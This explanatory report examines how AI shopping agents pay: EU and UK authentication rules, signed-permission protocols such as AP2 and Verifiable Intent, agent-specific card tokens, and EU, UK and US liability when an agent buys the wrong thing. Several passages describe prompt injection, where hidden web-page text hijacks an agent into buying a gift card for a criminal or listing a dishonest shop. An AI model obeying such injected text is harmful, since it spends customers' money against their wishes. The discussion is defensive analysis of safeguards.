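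This comes closer than a card mandate to what an agent's customer wants, because the bank has agreed to the conditions. Suppose a customer and a grocer agree on one order a week, for up to €80. The bank then has instructions to pay on those terms and grounds to refuse a request for €300. An agent could fill the basket each week without involving the customer in the payment. This still doesn't help the shoe customer, who has no agreement with shop B before the agent finds it.

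Article 85a applies from the day the PSR enters into force, 21 months before most of the regulation does. Banks could therefore offer such transfers while PSD2 still governs card payments.

The UK has a similar arrangement called variable recurring payments. These use open banking, which lets licensed firms start payments from a customer's account at another provider. The customer passes one check when authorising a firm to make payments within limits, typically a maximum per payment, a maximum per period and an end date. Later payments can vary in amount and go through without another check if they stay within those limits. The largest UK banks must support this for transfers between a customer's own accounts. Payments to businesses depend on commercial arrangements, and the industry planned to begin with lower-risk payees such as utilities and public bodies.

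For someone using an agent, the main advantage is that the bank enforces the limits. A cap of £120 per payment holds even if the agent misreads its instructions or a malicious web page manipulates it. With a trusted payee, the only cap may be the one the customer typed into the agent. However, a permission that covered any shop the agent might choose would go well beyond transfers between a customer's own accounts or payments to a utility, and banks would first have to decide how to handle fraud and complaints.

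Even when a payment needs no fresh check, the customer may have a right to ask for human review. Freshfields points out that UK data protection law may apply if an agent's payment relies on automated decision-making with no meaningful human review. Individuals generally have the right to know that a firm is using automated decision-making and to ask for a person to review the decision. This review can happen after the payment, so it need not delay the purchase, but the firm must be able to explain why its system made it.

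### Letting another company run the check

If no exemption fits, the issuer can let another company run the check. This already happens with digital wallets on phones, where the customer approves a card payment with a fingerprint and the wallet operator verifies it. Recital 119 of the PSR describes outsourcing agreements under which the issuer remains fully liable if the operator fails to apply the check, and has the right to audit the operator's security.

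An AI company with such agreements could put the approval in its own app. The customer would see the shoes, the size, the delivery date and the original instruction next to the fingerprint prompt, whereas a bank's message may contain little more than an amount and a shop's name. That could make the approval better informed, but the customer would still have to give it, because outsourcing changes who runs the check and each approval is still tied to one amount and payee.

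But each issuer would be accepting liability for software it did not write. Established wallet operators already verify fingerprints for many issuers, so an AI company may find it easier to hand the customer over to one of them. An agent could also pass the customer to the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an official app for proving one's identity, which PSPs will have to accept for strong customer authentication (Recital 111). The customer would still have to respond.

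Under recital 120, technical providers and card networks must support the check within their role. If their failure to provide the necessary services causes direct financial damage, they can be liable for up to the transaction amount. That amount is small for a pair of shoes, but a fault in a widely used agent could affect many purchases at once.

### What the European Banking Authority can change

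The thresholds of €30, €100, €250 and €500 do not appear in the PSR. The EBA will redraft the exemptions in new technical standards, which the Commission then adopts. For transaction risk analysis, the draft must specify when a remote payment counts as low-risk, which methods and models providers may use, and how to calculate fraud rates and divide them between issuers and merchants' PSPs. It must also cover reporting and audits. According to Recital 115, the aim is to get more providers to use this exemption, which could also help agents.

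Article 85(11) of the April text limits the grounds the EBA may consider for an exemption to the fraud risk, the amount and recurrence of the payment, the channel used to execute it, and whether the payer is a consumer. Who or what placed the order is not a separate ground. An exemption for agents would therefore need evidence of low fraud, a limit on amounts, or an argument that agents' purchases are a separate payment channel.

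The EBA cannot abolish dynamic linking, but Article 89 allows it to draft exemptions from that requirement and from the check as a whole. An exemption could conceivably let a customer pass a full check for one pair of shoes at up to €120 and let the agent choose the shop later. To justify this on grounds of fraud risk, the EBA would need data on how often such purchases involve fraud. Autonomous agents still make so few purchases that the data may not exist when the draft is due.

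Article 89 requires the EBA to weigh security against other aims, including neutrality between technologies and room for innovative ways to pay. The EBA must also review the standards regularly in light of new technology, so it need not wait for new legislation. The PSR's own review clause, Article 108 of the April text, does not mention AI or automated payers, and its main report is not due until seven years after entry into force. An earlier report, due after three years, must assess the regulation's scope, particularly for payment systems, card schemes and technical service providers. The Commission could use that report to consider the companies that run agents.

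## How payment networks record what a customer allowed an agent to buy

When an agent pays, the issuer receives a card credential, an amount and a shop's name, but it doesn't learn what the customer told the agent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* points out that a valid credential may show that an agent can pay without showing whether it should make a particular purchase.

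Card networks and technology companies want to fill that gap with cryptographically signed records of what a customer allowed an agent to do. The customer passes an authentication check once, when giving the permission. The shop and the payment firms then compare each purchase with the record and refuse any that don't fit. They don't have to contact the customer again or rely on the agent's account of its instructions.

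The signature is made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version had three signed records, which Google called mandates: one for the user's instructions, one for the basket and one for the payment. These signed permissions are unrelated to a merchant's standing mandate to collect payments.

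Google released version 0.2 of AP2 on 28 April 2026. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of record. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open or closed. An open record contains the customer's conditions, such as a maximum price, while a closed record describes the final basket or payment for one finished purchase.

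The shop receives the Checkout Mandate. The Payment Mandate goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and the credential provider, a firm such as a digital wallet that holds the customer's card details. The shop therefore doesn't need to see the customer's €120 limit, which it might treat as the price. A shop that processes its own payments could still see the limit.

The agent drafts both records, but it cannot approve them for the customer. AP2 requires the customer to approve them on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than an AI model. It could be part of the agent's app, a separate wallet or a browser. The firms that check the records must also use ordinary code.

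### When the customer is present

Suppose the customer is still awake when the agent finds the €109 pair at shop A. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes roughly these steps:

1. Shop A creates the order and signs it, which commits the shop to fulfilling it.
2. The agent chooses one of the customer's cards and drafts the two closed records.
3. The trusted screen shows the customer the details. The customer approves with a fingerprint, for example, and the screen signs both records.
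4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to shop A. The shop compares the record with its basket and starts the payment.
6. The shop's payment processor checks the Payment Mandate. The processor and the shop then issue signed receipts.

Both records contain a hash of the shop's order, which is a short code computed from the order's text. Changing the order changes the hash, so a thief who steals the Payment Mandate can't use it to pay for a different order. The issuer can still send a 3-D Secure challenge, which the customer then has to answer.

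The documentation acknowledges that an ordinary checkout could often replace this procedure, because the customer has seen and approved the final order anyway.

### When the customer is asleep

If the customer wants the agent to buy later, the agent first has to tell the customer how it interpreted the purchase request. The customer authenticates and approves the conditions, and the trusted screen signs the open records. The records include the agent's public key, so other software cannot use a copied permission.

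At three in the morning, shop B cuts its price. The agent fills a basket, shop B signs the order, and the agent signs the closed records with its own key. It presents them with the open records from the evening. The credential provider checks that the payment is within the limits, and shop B checks that the basket meets the conditions.

If shop B or the credential provider cannot tell whether the basket meets a condition, either can return an error and bring the customer back to approve the purchase. Under AP2, shops are expected to do this when the customer has not asked for a specific product, so a customer who gives a vague instruction may still have to approve the purchase, even in the middle of the night.

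Either the customer's wallet or the AI company can sign the open records. For the wallet to sign, it must hold a digital credential that an outside issuer has given the customer. A single credential works with many agents. The AI company can instead sign after the customer approves on the company's own screen. This is simpler, but every shop and payment firm has to decide whether to trust each AI company, and the signature shows only that the company vouches for the customer's approval. AP2 requires the company to keep its signing key where the agent can't access it.

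Neither arrangement removes the need for strong customer authentication, since the customer has approved a range of purchases and not one amount and payee.

### A signed permission for the running shoes

The customer asked for size 42 running shoes for under €120. AP2's standard fields cannot record the request in that form, because they describe products as a list of acceptable items, each with a title and an identifier that is often the shop's stock number. *Agents of Commerce* explains that in the original, looser version, an agent would ask the user to specify details such as the maximum price, size and colour.

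The agent therefore has to do some of its shopping in the evening. Suppose it finds a suitable model at shops A and B, and the customer approves both. In plain words, the permission would look like this:

| Term | Value | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One pair: item A-5521-42 or item B-0907-42 | Checkout Mandate |
| Shops | A and B | Both |
| Maximum payment | €119.99 | Payment Mandate |
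| Card | Card ending in 4242 | Payment Mandate |
| Agent | This agent's public key | Both |
| Signed | Monday, 22:00 | Both |
| Expires | Tuesday, 08:00 | Both |

The maximum applies to the whole payment, which settles whether the customer's €120 includes delivery. These are the results for some purchases the agent might attempt:

| Purchase | Result |
|---|---|
| Shop B, listed pair, €99 in total, 03:00 | Passes |
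| Shop A, listed pair, €109 in total, 03:00 | Passes, even if shop B is cheaper |
| Shop A, listed pair, €115 plus €7 delivery | Fails because the total is €122 |
| Shop C, same model, €89 in total | Fails because the customer did not list shop C |
| Shop A, size 43, €105 in total | Fails because it has a different item number |
| Shop B, listed pair and €6 socks, €105 in total | Fails because the socks are not on the list |
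| Shop B, listed pair, €99 in total, 09:00 | Fails because the permission has expired |

The agent can now switch from shop A to shop B, but it still can't take the best offer, which is at shop C. The customer could leave out the list of shops, but the purchase would then fail the item-number check unless the shops used the same number.

Developers can add new kinds of conditions to AP2, such as a minimum customer rating. A firm that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, so a new condition is useful only where the firms checking it have adopted it.

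AP2 recommends setting the shortest expiry that gives the agent enough time to finish. The permission in its example lasts one hour. A customer waiting for a sale may need a permission that lasts several weeks, and anyone who manipulates the agent could exploit it throughout that time.

The rule against using a permission twice is weaker than the table might suggest, because AP2 makes the shopping agent itself responsible for following it. After buying from shop B, the agent must not use the same permission at shop A. AP2 suggests that one way to enforce this is to have ordinary code check each record before the agent's key signs it. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject a second purchase, but AP2 does not require them to. Shop A cannot know about the order at shop B. If the agent breaks the rule and no one rejects the second purchase, the customer could be charged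 €208 for two pairs.

### Tokens for one agent

A signed permission doesn't move money, so an agent paying by card typically makes the payment with a token, a substitute for the card number that the network can restrict and cancel separately from the card. Phones already use tokens for contactless payments, and many shops use them for saved cards.

Mastercard announced Agent Pay, its programme for payments by AI agents, on 29 April 2025. Its Agentic Tokens build on existing tokens, according to the company's statement in Glenbrook's *Mastercard Unveils Agent Pay*. Eco, a payments company, describes each token as belonging to a specific agent, with limits for each session and merchant. Eco also reports that Citi and US Bank cardholders joined a pilot in September 2025 and that Mastercard extended the programme to all its US cardholders that November.

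When a customer adds a card to an agent, the network issues a token for it. The agent gives the token to the shop in place of the card number, and the shop's PSP sends it to the network as usual. The network recognises the token, applies its limits, and forwards the request to the issuer with the real card number. Legal Context Protocol, which summarises several of these systems, describes a Mastercard security code that fits into the ordinary card fields, so the shop doesn't need to change its software.

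If the customer stops trusting the agent, the issuer or network can cancel the agent's token. The card and other agents' tokens keep working. The cancellation takes effect quickly because every payment with the token has to go through the network.

A signed permission is harder to cancel because the signature remains valid after the customer changes their mind, and a shop that checks only the signature will not notice the cancellation. AP2 recommends that the agent's software notify users and let them manage their active permissions, but it leaves ways to manage them outside that software for later. This is a problem if the customer is cancelling because of the agent, though cancelling the token would at least stop the payment.

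Visa announced a similar programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, the day after Mastercard announced its own. The customer sets spending limits and conditions, and Visa gives the agent a token instead of the card details. Visa also receives information about the agent's purchases in real time, so it can enforce the limits and help with disputes. A separate Visa standard, the Trusted Agent Protocol, helps shops recognise agents that visit their sites. Birch dates Visa's announcement of live agent transactions to July 2026. In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

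OpenAI and Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, when ChatGPT began selling goods from US Etsy sellers. In that first version, the customer confirmed each order in the chat. Stripe then issued a Shared Payment Token that one seller could charge up to a fixed amount before it expired. The seller received no permission signed by the customer, so it had to trust that OpenAI had obtained the customer's approval.

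A token's limits can also allow purchases that a signed permission would rule out. A manipulated agent could use a token that allows up to €120 at shop B to buy a €100 gift card there. Shop B would have to refuse that purchase under the AP2 permission, because the gift card is not on the list.

### Proving the customer's intent

Mastercard worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a standard for providing evidence of what the customer approved. The Paypers reports that consumers, merchants and issuers can consult the record in a dispute, and that Mastercard intends the standard to work with different agents, devices and wallets.

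A Verifiable Intent record has up to three layers. In the first, the credential provider signs a credential, valid for about a year, that links the customer's identity and card to a key on the customer's device. In the second, the customer uses that key to sign either a finished purchase or a set of conditions. If the customer signed conditions, the record includes the agent's key, and the agent signs the eventual purchase as a third layer. Anyone checking the record can follow the keys from the credential provider to the customer and then to the agent.

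According to Legal Context Protocol, the customer's layer lasts about 15 minutes for a finished purchase and between 24 hours and 30 days for a set of conditions. The overnight shoe purchase would fit within the second limit, but a customer waiting for a sale two months away would have to sign again.

Legal Context Protocol also lists merchant categories and geographic areas among the possible limits. With these, the shoe customer might approve any shoe shop in the EU without naming one. However, Borthwick's draft, which proposes further kinds of conditions, lists only limits such as named merchants, specific items, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat purchases. So it is unclear whether such a broad permission would work in practice.

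Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, to turn into common standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how the parties communicate a customer's consent, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. But the two overlap, because AP2's records are also signed evidence.

Kaushik also warns that without coordination, protocols will represent consent and limits in different ways. Even AP2's own documentation is inconsistent. It requires the maximum payment in whole cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50. If one firm reads a limit of 12,000 as cents and another reads it as euros, the first will treat the customer's limit as €120 and the second as €12,000.

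The alliance's work covers users' instructions, the authentication of agents, and the delegation of purchases within limits the user has approved, according to National Technology News' *Google backs development of open standards for agentic payments*. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026), the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still urging the industry to establish open standards.

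EMVCo, which maintains 3-D Secure, is working on the Digital Payment Credential, a signed digital record for authenticating card payments that could identify the customer. EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for the credential's data in June. AP2's documentation already uses this kind of credential in an example where the customer's wallet signs the permission.

### Budgets and changes of mind

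Permission to buy one pair of shoes is fairly easy to check because it covers one purchase. PYMNTS gives the harder example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may be within the limit and the fourth may exceed it, even though the credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

AP2 has a field for a total budget, but someone must track spending against it. A single credential provider can do this if it handles every purchase. If the customer uses cards from two providers, each may see only part of the spending.

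EMVCo's draft framework for agent payments, released on 1 September (EMVCo, 2026), addresses this problem with "Intent Services". Payment firms and shops could register a customer's permission with a shared service and look it up before, during and after a purchase. The service would record whether the permission was still active, so it could also help with cancellations and the second pair of shoes. EMVCo presents the service as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent.

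The drawbacks of a shared record are that it would have to be available whenever an agent might buy something and that it would contain what people plan to buy as well as what they have bought. To protect privacy, AP2 instead shows each firm only the conditions it needs to check.

EMVCo may later develop ways to identify the agent and to mark a payment as coming from one. The issuer would then know that unusual behaviour came from an agent, not necessarily a thief. Comments on the draft closed on 30 September, and nobody has to adopt it yet. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. A reliable way to withdraw permission might persuade some of the rest to let agents authorise payments.

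### How the systems compare

| System | What records the permission | Who checks the purchase | How the permission ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Open records signed by the customer's wallet or the AI company | Shop, credential provider, network and payment processor | Purchase or expiry; cancellation through the agent's software | Version 0.2 published; FIDO is continuing the work |
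| Verifiable Intent | Conditions signed with the customer's device key | Shop, network and issuer | Expiry | Published; now with FIDO |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A token for one agent | Mastercard and the issuer | Cancellation of the token | Live in the US |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The customer's instructions and a token | Visa and the issuer | Cancellation of the token | Live |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | A token for one seller and a maximum amount | Stripe and the seller's payment firm | Payment, expiry or cancellation | First used in September 2025 |
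| EMVCo's Intent Services | An entry in a shared service | Any authorised participant | A change of status in the service | Draft |

The systems also differ in when they involve the customer again. OpenAI and Stripe's first version asked for approval of every order, so an agent using it could not have bought the shoes overnight. AP2 and Verifiable Intent ask again when the agent would act outside the signed conditions or when the permission expires. The issuer can also ask for a check in any of the card-based systems.

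A single agent may have to use several of these systems. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because that probably won't happen. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the two card networks and Ant International, a payments company, are trying to make their protocols compatible. Unless they succeed, a customer's permission may be valid at one shop but unreadable at another.

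### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can show that the customer approved a text, but the agent wrote that text. If the customer wanted trail-running shoes and the agent listed road shoes, every later check will pass. The customer can catch the mistake only by reading the screen carefully before signing.

In AP2, a customer can read the details carefully and still approve the wrong item. The customer sees a title such as "Running shoe, size 42", but the rule for checking the basket compares item numbers, not titles. If the agent attaches the number for size 43 to that title, the customer approves size 42 and the shop, following the rule, accepts an order for size 43. Shops could prevent this by also comparing titles, or by signing their product listings before the customer approves them.

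An agent can also make a poor choice within a correct permission. It could buy the €109 pair when the €99 pair was available, because it made a mistake or because text on a web page manipulated it. AP2's documentation assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so the protocol relies on the signed limits to contain the damage.

That answer is reasonable for the shoes, where the worst purchase the conditions allow is one suitable pair at a slightly high price. It is much less reassuring for a permission to spend $300 a month at any grocer, because a manipulated agent could waste the whole amount without breaking a condition. The agent also drafts the conditions, so an attacker who manipulates it before the customer signs could get a dishonest shop onto the list.

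Borthwick also points out that the limits in Verifiable Intent do not make a purchase depend on circumstances at the time the agent buys. Suppose a customer authorises an agent to buy running shoes for a race, and the organisers cancel the race while the customer is asleep. The permission is still valid, so the agent may buy shoes the customer no longer wants. A cancellation service such as EMVCo's would help only if the customer woke up in time to use it.

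If the customer complains, the signed records can show which conditions the customer approved and which purchase the agent made. But the issuer may hold only the payment half of those records. To see which goods the customer allowed, it needs the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent. AP2 does not yet define an automated way to request that mandate or set how long anyone must keep it.

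## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

Authentication shows that the rightful user of a card or account is behind a payment. Authorisation is the payer's consent to that payment. A customer who approves €109 to shop A with a fingerprint does both at once, so the difference rarely mattered. With an agent, a customer can pass the authentication check on Monday evening and find on Tuesday that the agent has bought something they never wanted. Troy Mann of FIS, a payments technology company, asks in PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026) who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it.

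Refund rules in the EU, the UK and the US depend mainly on whether the customer authorised the payment. If they did not, the bank usually has to refund most or all of it. If they did but regret it, they generally have to take it up with the shop.

### Refunds in the EU and the UK

Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The payer and the provider agree on the form of that consent in their contract. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that one consent can cover a series of payments, so a customer could agree with their bank to consent in advance to whatever an agent buys within set criteria.

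The provider must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. If the customer denies having authorised the payment, Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* requires the provider to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical faults. Even then, a record that somebody used the card does not necessarily prove consent, so a log showing that an agent presented a valid token doesn't settle the dispute.

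Customers can lose part or all of the refund. Article 74, in PSD2's consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), lets providers charge them up to €50 if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card, unless the customer couldn't have noticed the loss beforehand. Customers who fail to protect their credentials, intentionally or through gross negligence, bear the whole loss. This could include a customer who typed a banking password into an obscure browser extension. A customer who added a card to an agent through the card network's own token programme has a much better defence, because the network designed that programme for agents.

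If the issuer did not require strong customer authentication, even a grossly negligent customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. If the shop or its payment service provider failed to accept strong customer authentication, it has to compensate the issuer. An issuer that lets an agent's purchases through without authentication is therefore relying on few customers disputing them. The rule covers only unauthorised payments, so a customer who consented to a purchase cannot get the money back merely because nobody required authentication.

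The UK has kept the same basic scheme, with a cap of £35 in place of €50. Pinsent Masons writes in *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* that it is unclear who is liable for an agent's mistakes, and that it could be the consumer, the AI developer, the PSP or the merchant. A user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any single purchase. The firm suggests that regulators may ask first whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits, and then whether each purchase stayed within them. The company deploying the AI might have to take some responsibility for keeping purchases within those limits. Current UK law has no such two-part test.

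### What the Payment Services Regulation changes

The European Parliament's economic committee approved the PSR on 1 December 2026, and a final vote is listed for 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The article numbers below come from the April text.

Article 55 changes what the provider has to prove. PSD2 refers to proof that the payment was authenticated, but the PSR requires proof that it was *authorised*, and even strong customer authentication is not necessarily enough to show that. Before rejecting a claim, the provider must invite the customer to explain what happened, and it cannot treat silence as an admission. This will give banks more reason to want signed permissions.

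Under Article 49, a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the user's consent. This covers a thief with stolen credentials and may also cover one who takes control of an agent.

Article 60 of the PSR protects the customer from losses on an unauthorised payment if either the issuer or the merchant's PSP exempted it from the check. If the merchant's PSP applied the exemption, it must cover the issuer's loss. The customer is also protected if the issuer should have required a check but didn't, which could easily happen when a shop wrongly labels an agent's purchase as merchant-initiated.

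Two other provisions could prevent losses. Providers must let customers set a spending limit for each payment instrument, per transaction or per period, and must refuse any order above it. A remote increase to the limit takes effect after four hours by default, which gives the customer some time to notice a problem. Under Article 65, a provider with objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment. If it doesn't, the customer bears no loss unless they committed the fraud.

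Under Article 58 of the Council of the European Union's text, technical service providers and card schemes that fail to support strong customer authentication must compensate the shop or the payment service providers (PSPs), not the customer. They owe compensation in proportion to their failure and within the scope of their contract. A wallet company whose fingerprint service breaks down could have to pay. The maker of a shopping agent that works only for the customer probably would not, because Article 58 applies to companies that serve shops or PSPs. The article also doesn't cover an agent that chooses badly after authentication has worked.

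### Whether software can be a "person" in US law

US law treats debit and credit cards differently. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from bank accounts. A consumer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it can lose at most $50, and one who reports it within 60 days can lose at most $500. After 60 days there is no cap. The bank must prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

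Under 12 CFR 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If a parent lends a teenager a debit card to buy petrol and the teenager buys concert tickets with it, the parent cannot make the bank refund them.

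The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, asks whether a consumer who connects an agent to an account has "provided" a means of access in this sense. If so, the consumer may have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

On one reading of Regulation E, the consumer bears the loss until they notify the bank. Software isn't a person, but the regulation counts organisations as persons, and many agents run on a company's servers. The consumer gave that company the card details, so on this reading they are liable even though the company's software exceeded its instructions.

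On the other reading, the agent is a tool, like a browser. Nobody gives a browser the means of access in the legal sense, so the exclusion does not apply. But the consumer may then have initiated the transfer using the agent, and a transfer is unauthorised only if *another* person initiated it. A consumer whose agent misreads an instruction could therefore lose on both readings. The tool reading helps the consumer most when a criminal takes over the agent, because the criminal is another person and the consumer never gave them the means of access.

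If the card network issues a token directly to the agent with the bank's approval, the consumer can argue that the bank and the network supplied the means of access. The bank would answer that the consumer asked them to. An agent that runs entirely on the consumer's computer is easier to treat as the consumer's tool, because no outside company holds the card details.

Regulation Z caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and the issuer again has to prove authorisation. Use is not unauthorised if the person had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on how things look from outside, and a shop that receives a valid card from a customer's usual agent cannot see a private spending limit. The agent may therefore appear to have authority that the customer never gave it. The white paper calls it unclear at best how this test applies to AI agents.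 It also cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use the account. The cardholder couldn't claim unauthorised use, because they had benefited from the arrangement.

### Four bad purchases

Suppose a customer has given an agent a card and asked for size 42 running shoes for no more than €120. The US answers assume the same prices in dollars. Card-network rules apply in addition to the law. Their zero-liability policies protect customers more than the US statutory caps do. They also provide for chargebacks, in which the issuer reverses a payment through the network and recovers the money from the merchant's payment service provider, which usually takes it from the merchant.

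| Purchase | EU payment law | US law | Card-network rules | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 43 for €109 | Customer, who can usually return the shoes | Customer | Customer | Fairly high |
| Size 42 for €150 | Probably the issuer | Probably the customer, especially with a debit card | Depends on whether the issuer accepts that the payment was unauthorised | Low |
| Counterfeit pair for €99 from a fake shop | Customer | Debit: customer. Credit: shop's side, through the issuer | Shop or its PSP | Fairly high for cards |
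| €100 gift card after a hijacking | Issuer | Credit: issuer, above $50. Debit: open | Issuer or shop's side | Moderate in the EU, low for US debit cards |

Suppose a customer agrees to pay a shop up to €120, and the agent stays within that limit but orders the wrong size. The shop sends what the agent ordered. The law firm Taylor Wessing would generally treat the payment as unauthorised, because the purchase does not meet all the customer's criteria, and would hold liable the payment service provider that enabled the customer to use the agent. That goes too far for most agents, because PSD2 defines a payment as a movement of funds, irrespective of the underlying obligations between payer and payee. The customer agreed to the payment, and the size is a matter for the contract of sale. The firm's reading is more convincing if the bank offers the agent itself and has agreed that the customer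 consents only to purchases that match the instructions.

The loss is small in the EU because consumers can generally return goods bought online within 14 days and may have to pay only the postage. US customers depend more on the shop's own returns policy. A chargeback over the agent's mistake would probably fail because the shop can show that it delivered what the agent ordered. But if the agent orders size 42 and the shop sends 43, the customer has a good claim against the shop under any of these systems.

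The customer has a stronger case if the agent pays €150 when the limit was €120, because the amount is part of the payment itself. The issuer could reply that its contract treats a valid token as consent, and that nobody told it about the limit. Much then depends on the card's terms and on where the customer set the limit. A limit in a signed permission would be good evidence, and one the issuer had agreed to enforce would be better. A sentence typed into a chat with the agent is weaker evidence, particularly if the AI company holds the only copy.

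An EU customer has another argument even if the payment was authorised. Under Article 76 of PSD2, a payer has eight weeks to claim a refund of a payment initiated by or through the payee if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge exceeded what the payer could reasonably have expected. A card payment is initiated through the payee, here the shop, and the customer's instruction that evening specified only a maximum. The issuer would argue that the agent specified exactly €150 at checkout. This question did not have to be considered when PSD2 was drafted, and whether Article 76 applies depends on whether the authorisation was the customer's instruction or the agent's order.

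In the US, a debit card customer probably bears the loss, for the same reasons as in the example of the parent and the teenager. A credit card customer has to overcome the argument that the agent had apparent authority. Keeping the shoes could weaken either customer's claim, because it looks like a benefit. An issuer may still refund the purchase under a zero-liability policy, and Visa's question of what the consumer really intended would favour a customer who never meant to pay €150.

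**The fake shop.** The agent finds a pair for €99 on a site that imitates a well-known brand, and a counterfeit arrives. The customer was deceived about the goods, but the payment went to the intended shop for the intended amount, so EU payment law generally treats it as authorised. The PSR's new refund for impersonation fraud won't help because it covers only fraud by criminals who pose as the consumer's own bank. The Portugal Brief notes that it excludes payments to someone posing as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser. The duty to suspend suspicious payments could help if the issuer had already received complaints about the site.

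Cards give better protection here than the refund rules do. Network dispute rules cover counterfeit goods, and if the shop has disappeared, its payment service provider has to absorb the loss. US credit card holders also have a statutory right to dispute charges for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The fact that an agent chose the shop makes little difference to these claims.

A customer who paid by bank transfer has no chargeback. In the UK, payment service providers must reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a transfer. Pinsent Masons expects regulators will need to extend this requirement to cases where a deceptive product listing or hidden instruction manipulates an agent. Until they do, a bank could argue that the criminal tricked the software rather than the customer.

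If hidden text on a web page hijacks the agent and makes it buy a €100 gift card and send the code to a criminal, the payment is unauthorised under Article 49 of the PSR, because a third party started it for their own benefit. That distinguishes it from the size 43 purchase, even though the amount is within the limit. It is probably unauthorised under PSD2 too, because the customer never consented to the criminal's instruction.

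The issuer can reply that the agent is like a person tricked into paying by a fraudster, whose payment would usually count as authorised. This comparison is weak because the customer made no decision about the gift card. The issuer can also argue that the customer was grossly negligent in giving credentials to software that attackers are known to manipulate. That argument fails if the issuer did not require strong customer authentication, and it probably did not if the purchase happened overnight.

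A US credit card customer should lose at most $50, and usually nothing under the networks' zero-liability policies. The debit card case is harder. Regulation E protects a consumer if a criminal obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery, but here the criminal manipulated an agent that already had it, without obtaining it. A bank could argue that the customer gave the card to the agent's operator and must bear what followed. The customer could answer that the criminal initiated the transfer and had no authority from anyone. The customer's argument seems better, though the regulation's wording does not rule out the bank's.

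Once the customer has a refund, the issuer and the shop's side have to divide the loss. Under card-network rules, the issuer generally bears a fraud loss if the shop used 3-D Secure, and the shop usually bears it otherwise.

### What banks, merchants, agent makers and consumers want

Banks expect customers to call them first, whoever made the mistake. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that if agents multiply transactions, enquiries about them will grow in proportion. It suggests private network rules that would bind agent developers, merchants and marketplaces as well as banks, rather than immediate legislation, which it considers unlikely and possibly unnecessary. Some participants at its autumn 2025 symposium proposed that banks should not be liable for AI-related incidents if the banks did not know that a third party was using an agent.

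Merchants have a clear interest in being paid for orders they filled correctly. A shop that delivers size 43 to an agent that ordered size 43 has done nothing wrong, and a signed permission would help it contest a chargeback. In return, merchants may have more work to do at checkout. Pinsent Masons raises the possibility of rules under which retailers would be expected to verify an agent's authority before completing a sale, which would weaken a shop's claim to the money if it skipped this step.

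An AI company that only supplies technology and never holds customers' money may not need a payment licence, according to Taylor Wessing, as long as a payment service provider (PSP) handles the payment. The PSP then owes any refund and must try to recover the money from the AI company under their contract. If the PSP cannot tell why the agent bought the wrong item, it will struggle both to reject the customer's claim and to pass on the cost. Pinsent Masons suggests that a new regulated category for payments started by agents could make responsibility clearer, but it would also bring some agent makers under payment regulation.

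Consumer advocates, including the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, took part in the US symposium, which did not attribute remarks to individual participants. Attendees doubted that many consumers would sue an agent's maker over a small loss. Legal fees can exceed the price of a pair of shoes, and most online tools have arbitration clauses that restrict class actions, so automatic bank refunds help consumers far more than a right to sue. In the UK, Pinsent Masons expects stronger consumer protections, such as rights to pause, reverse or cap an agent's activity and to contest its purchases.

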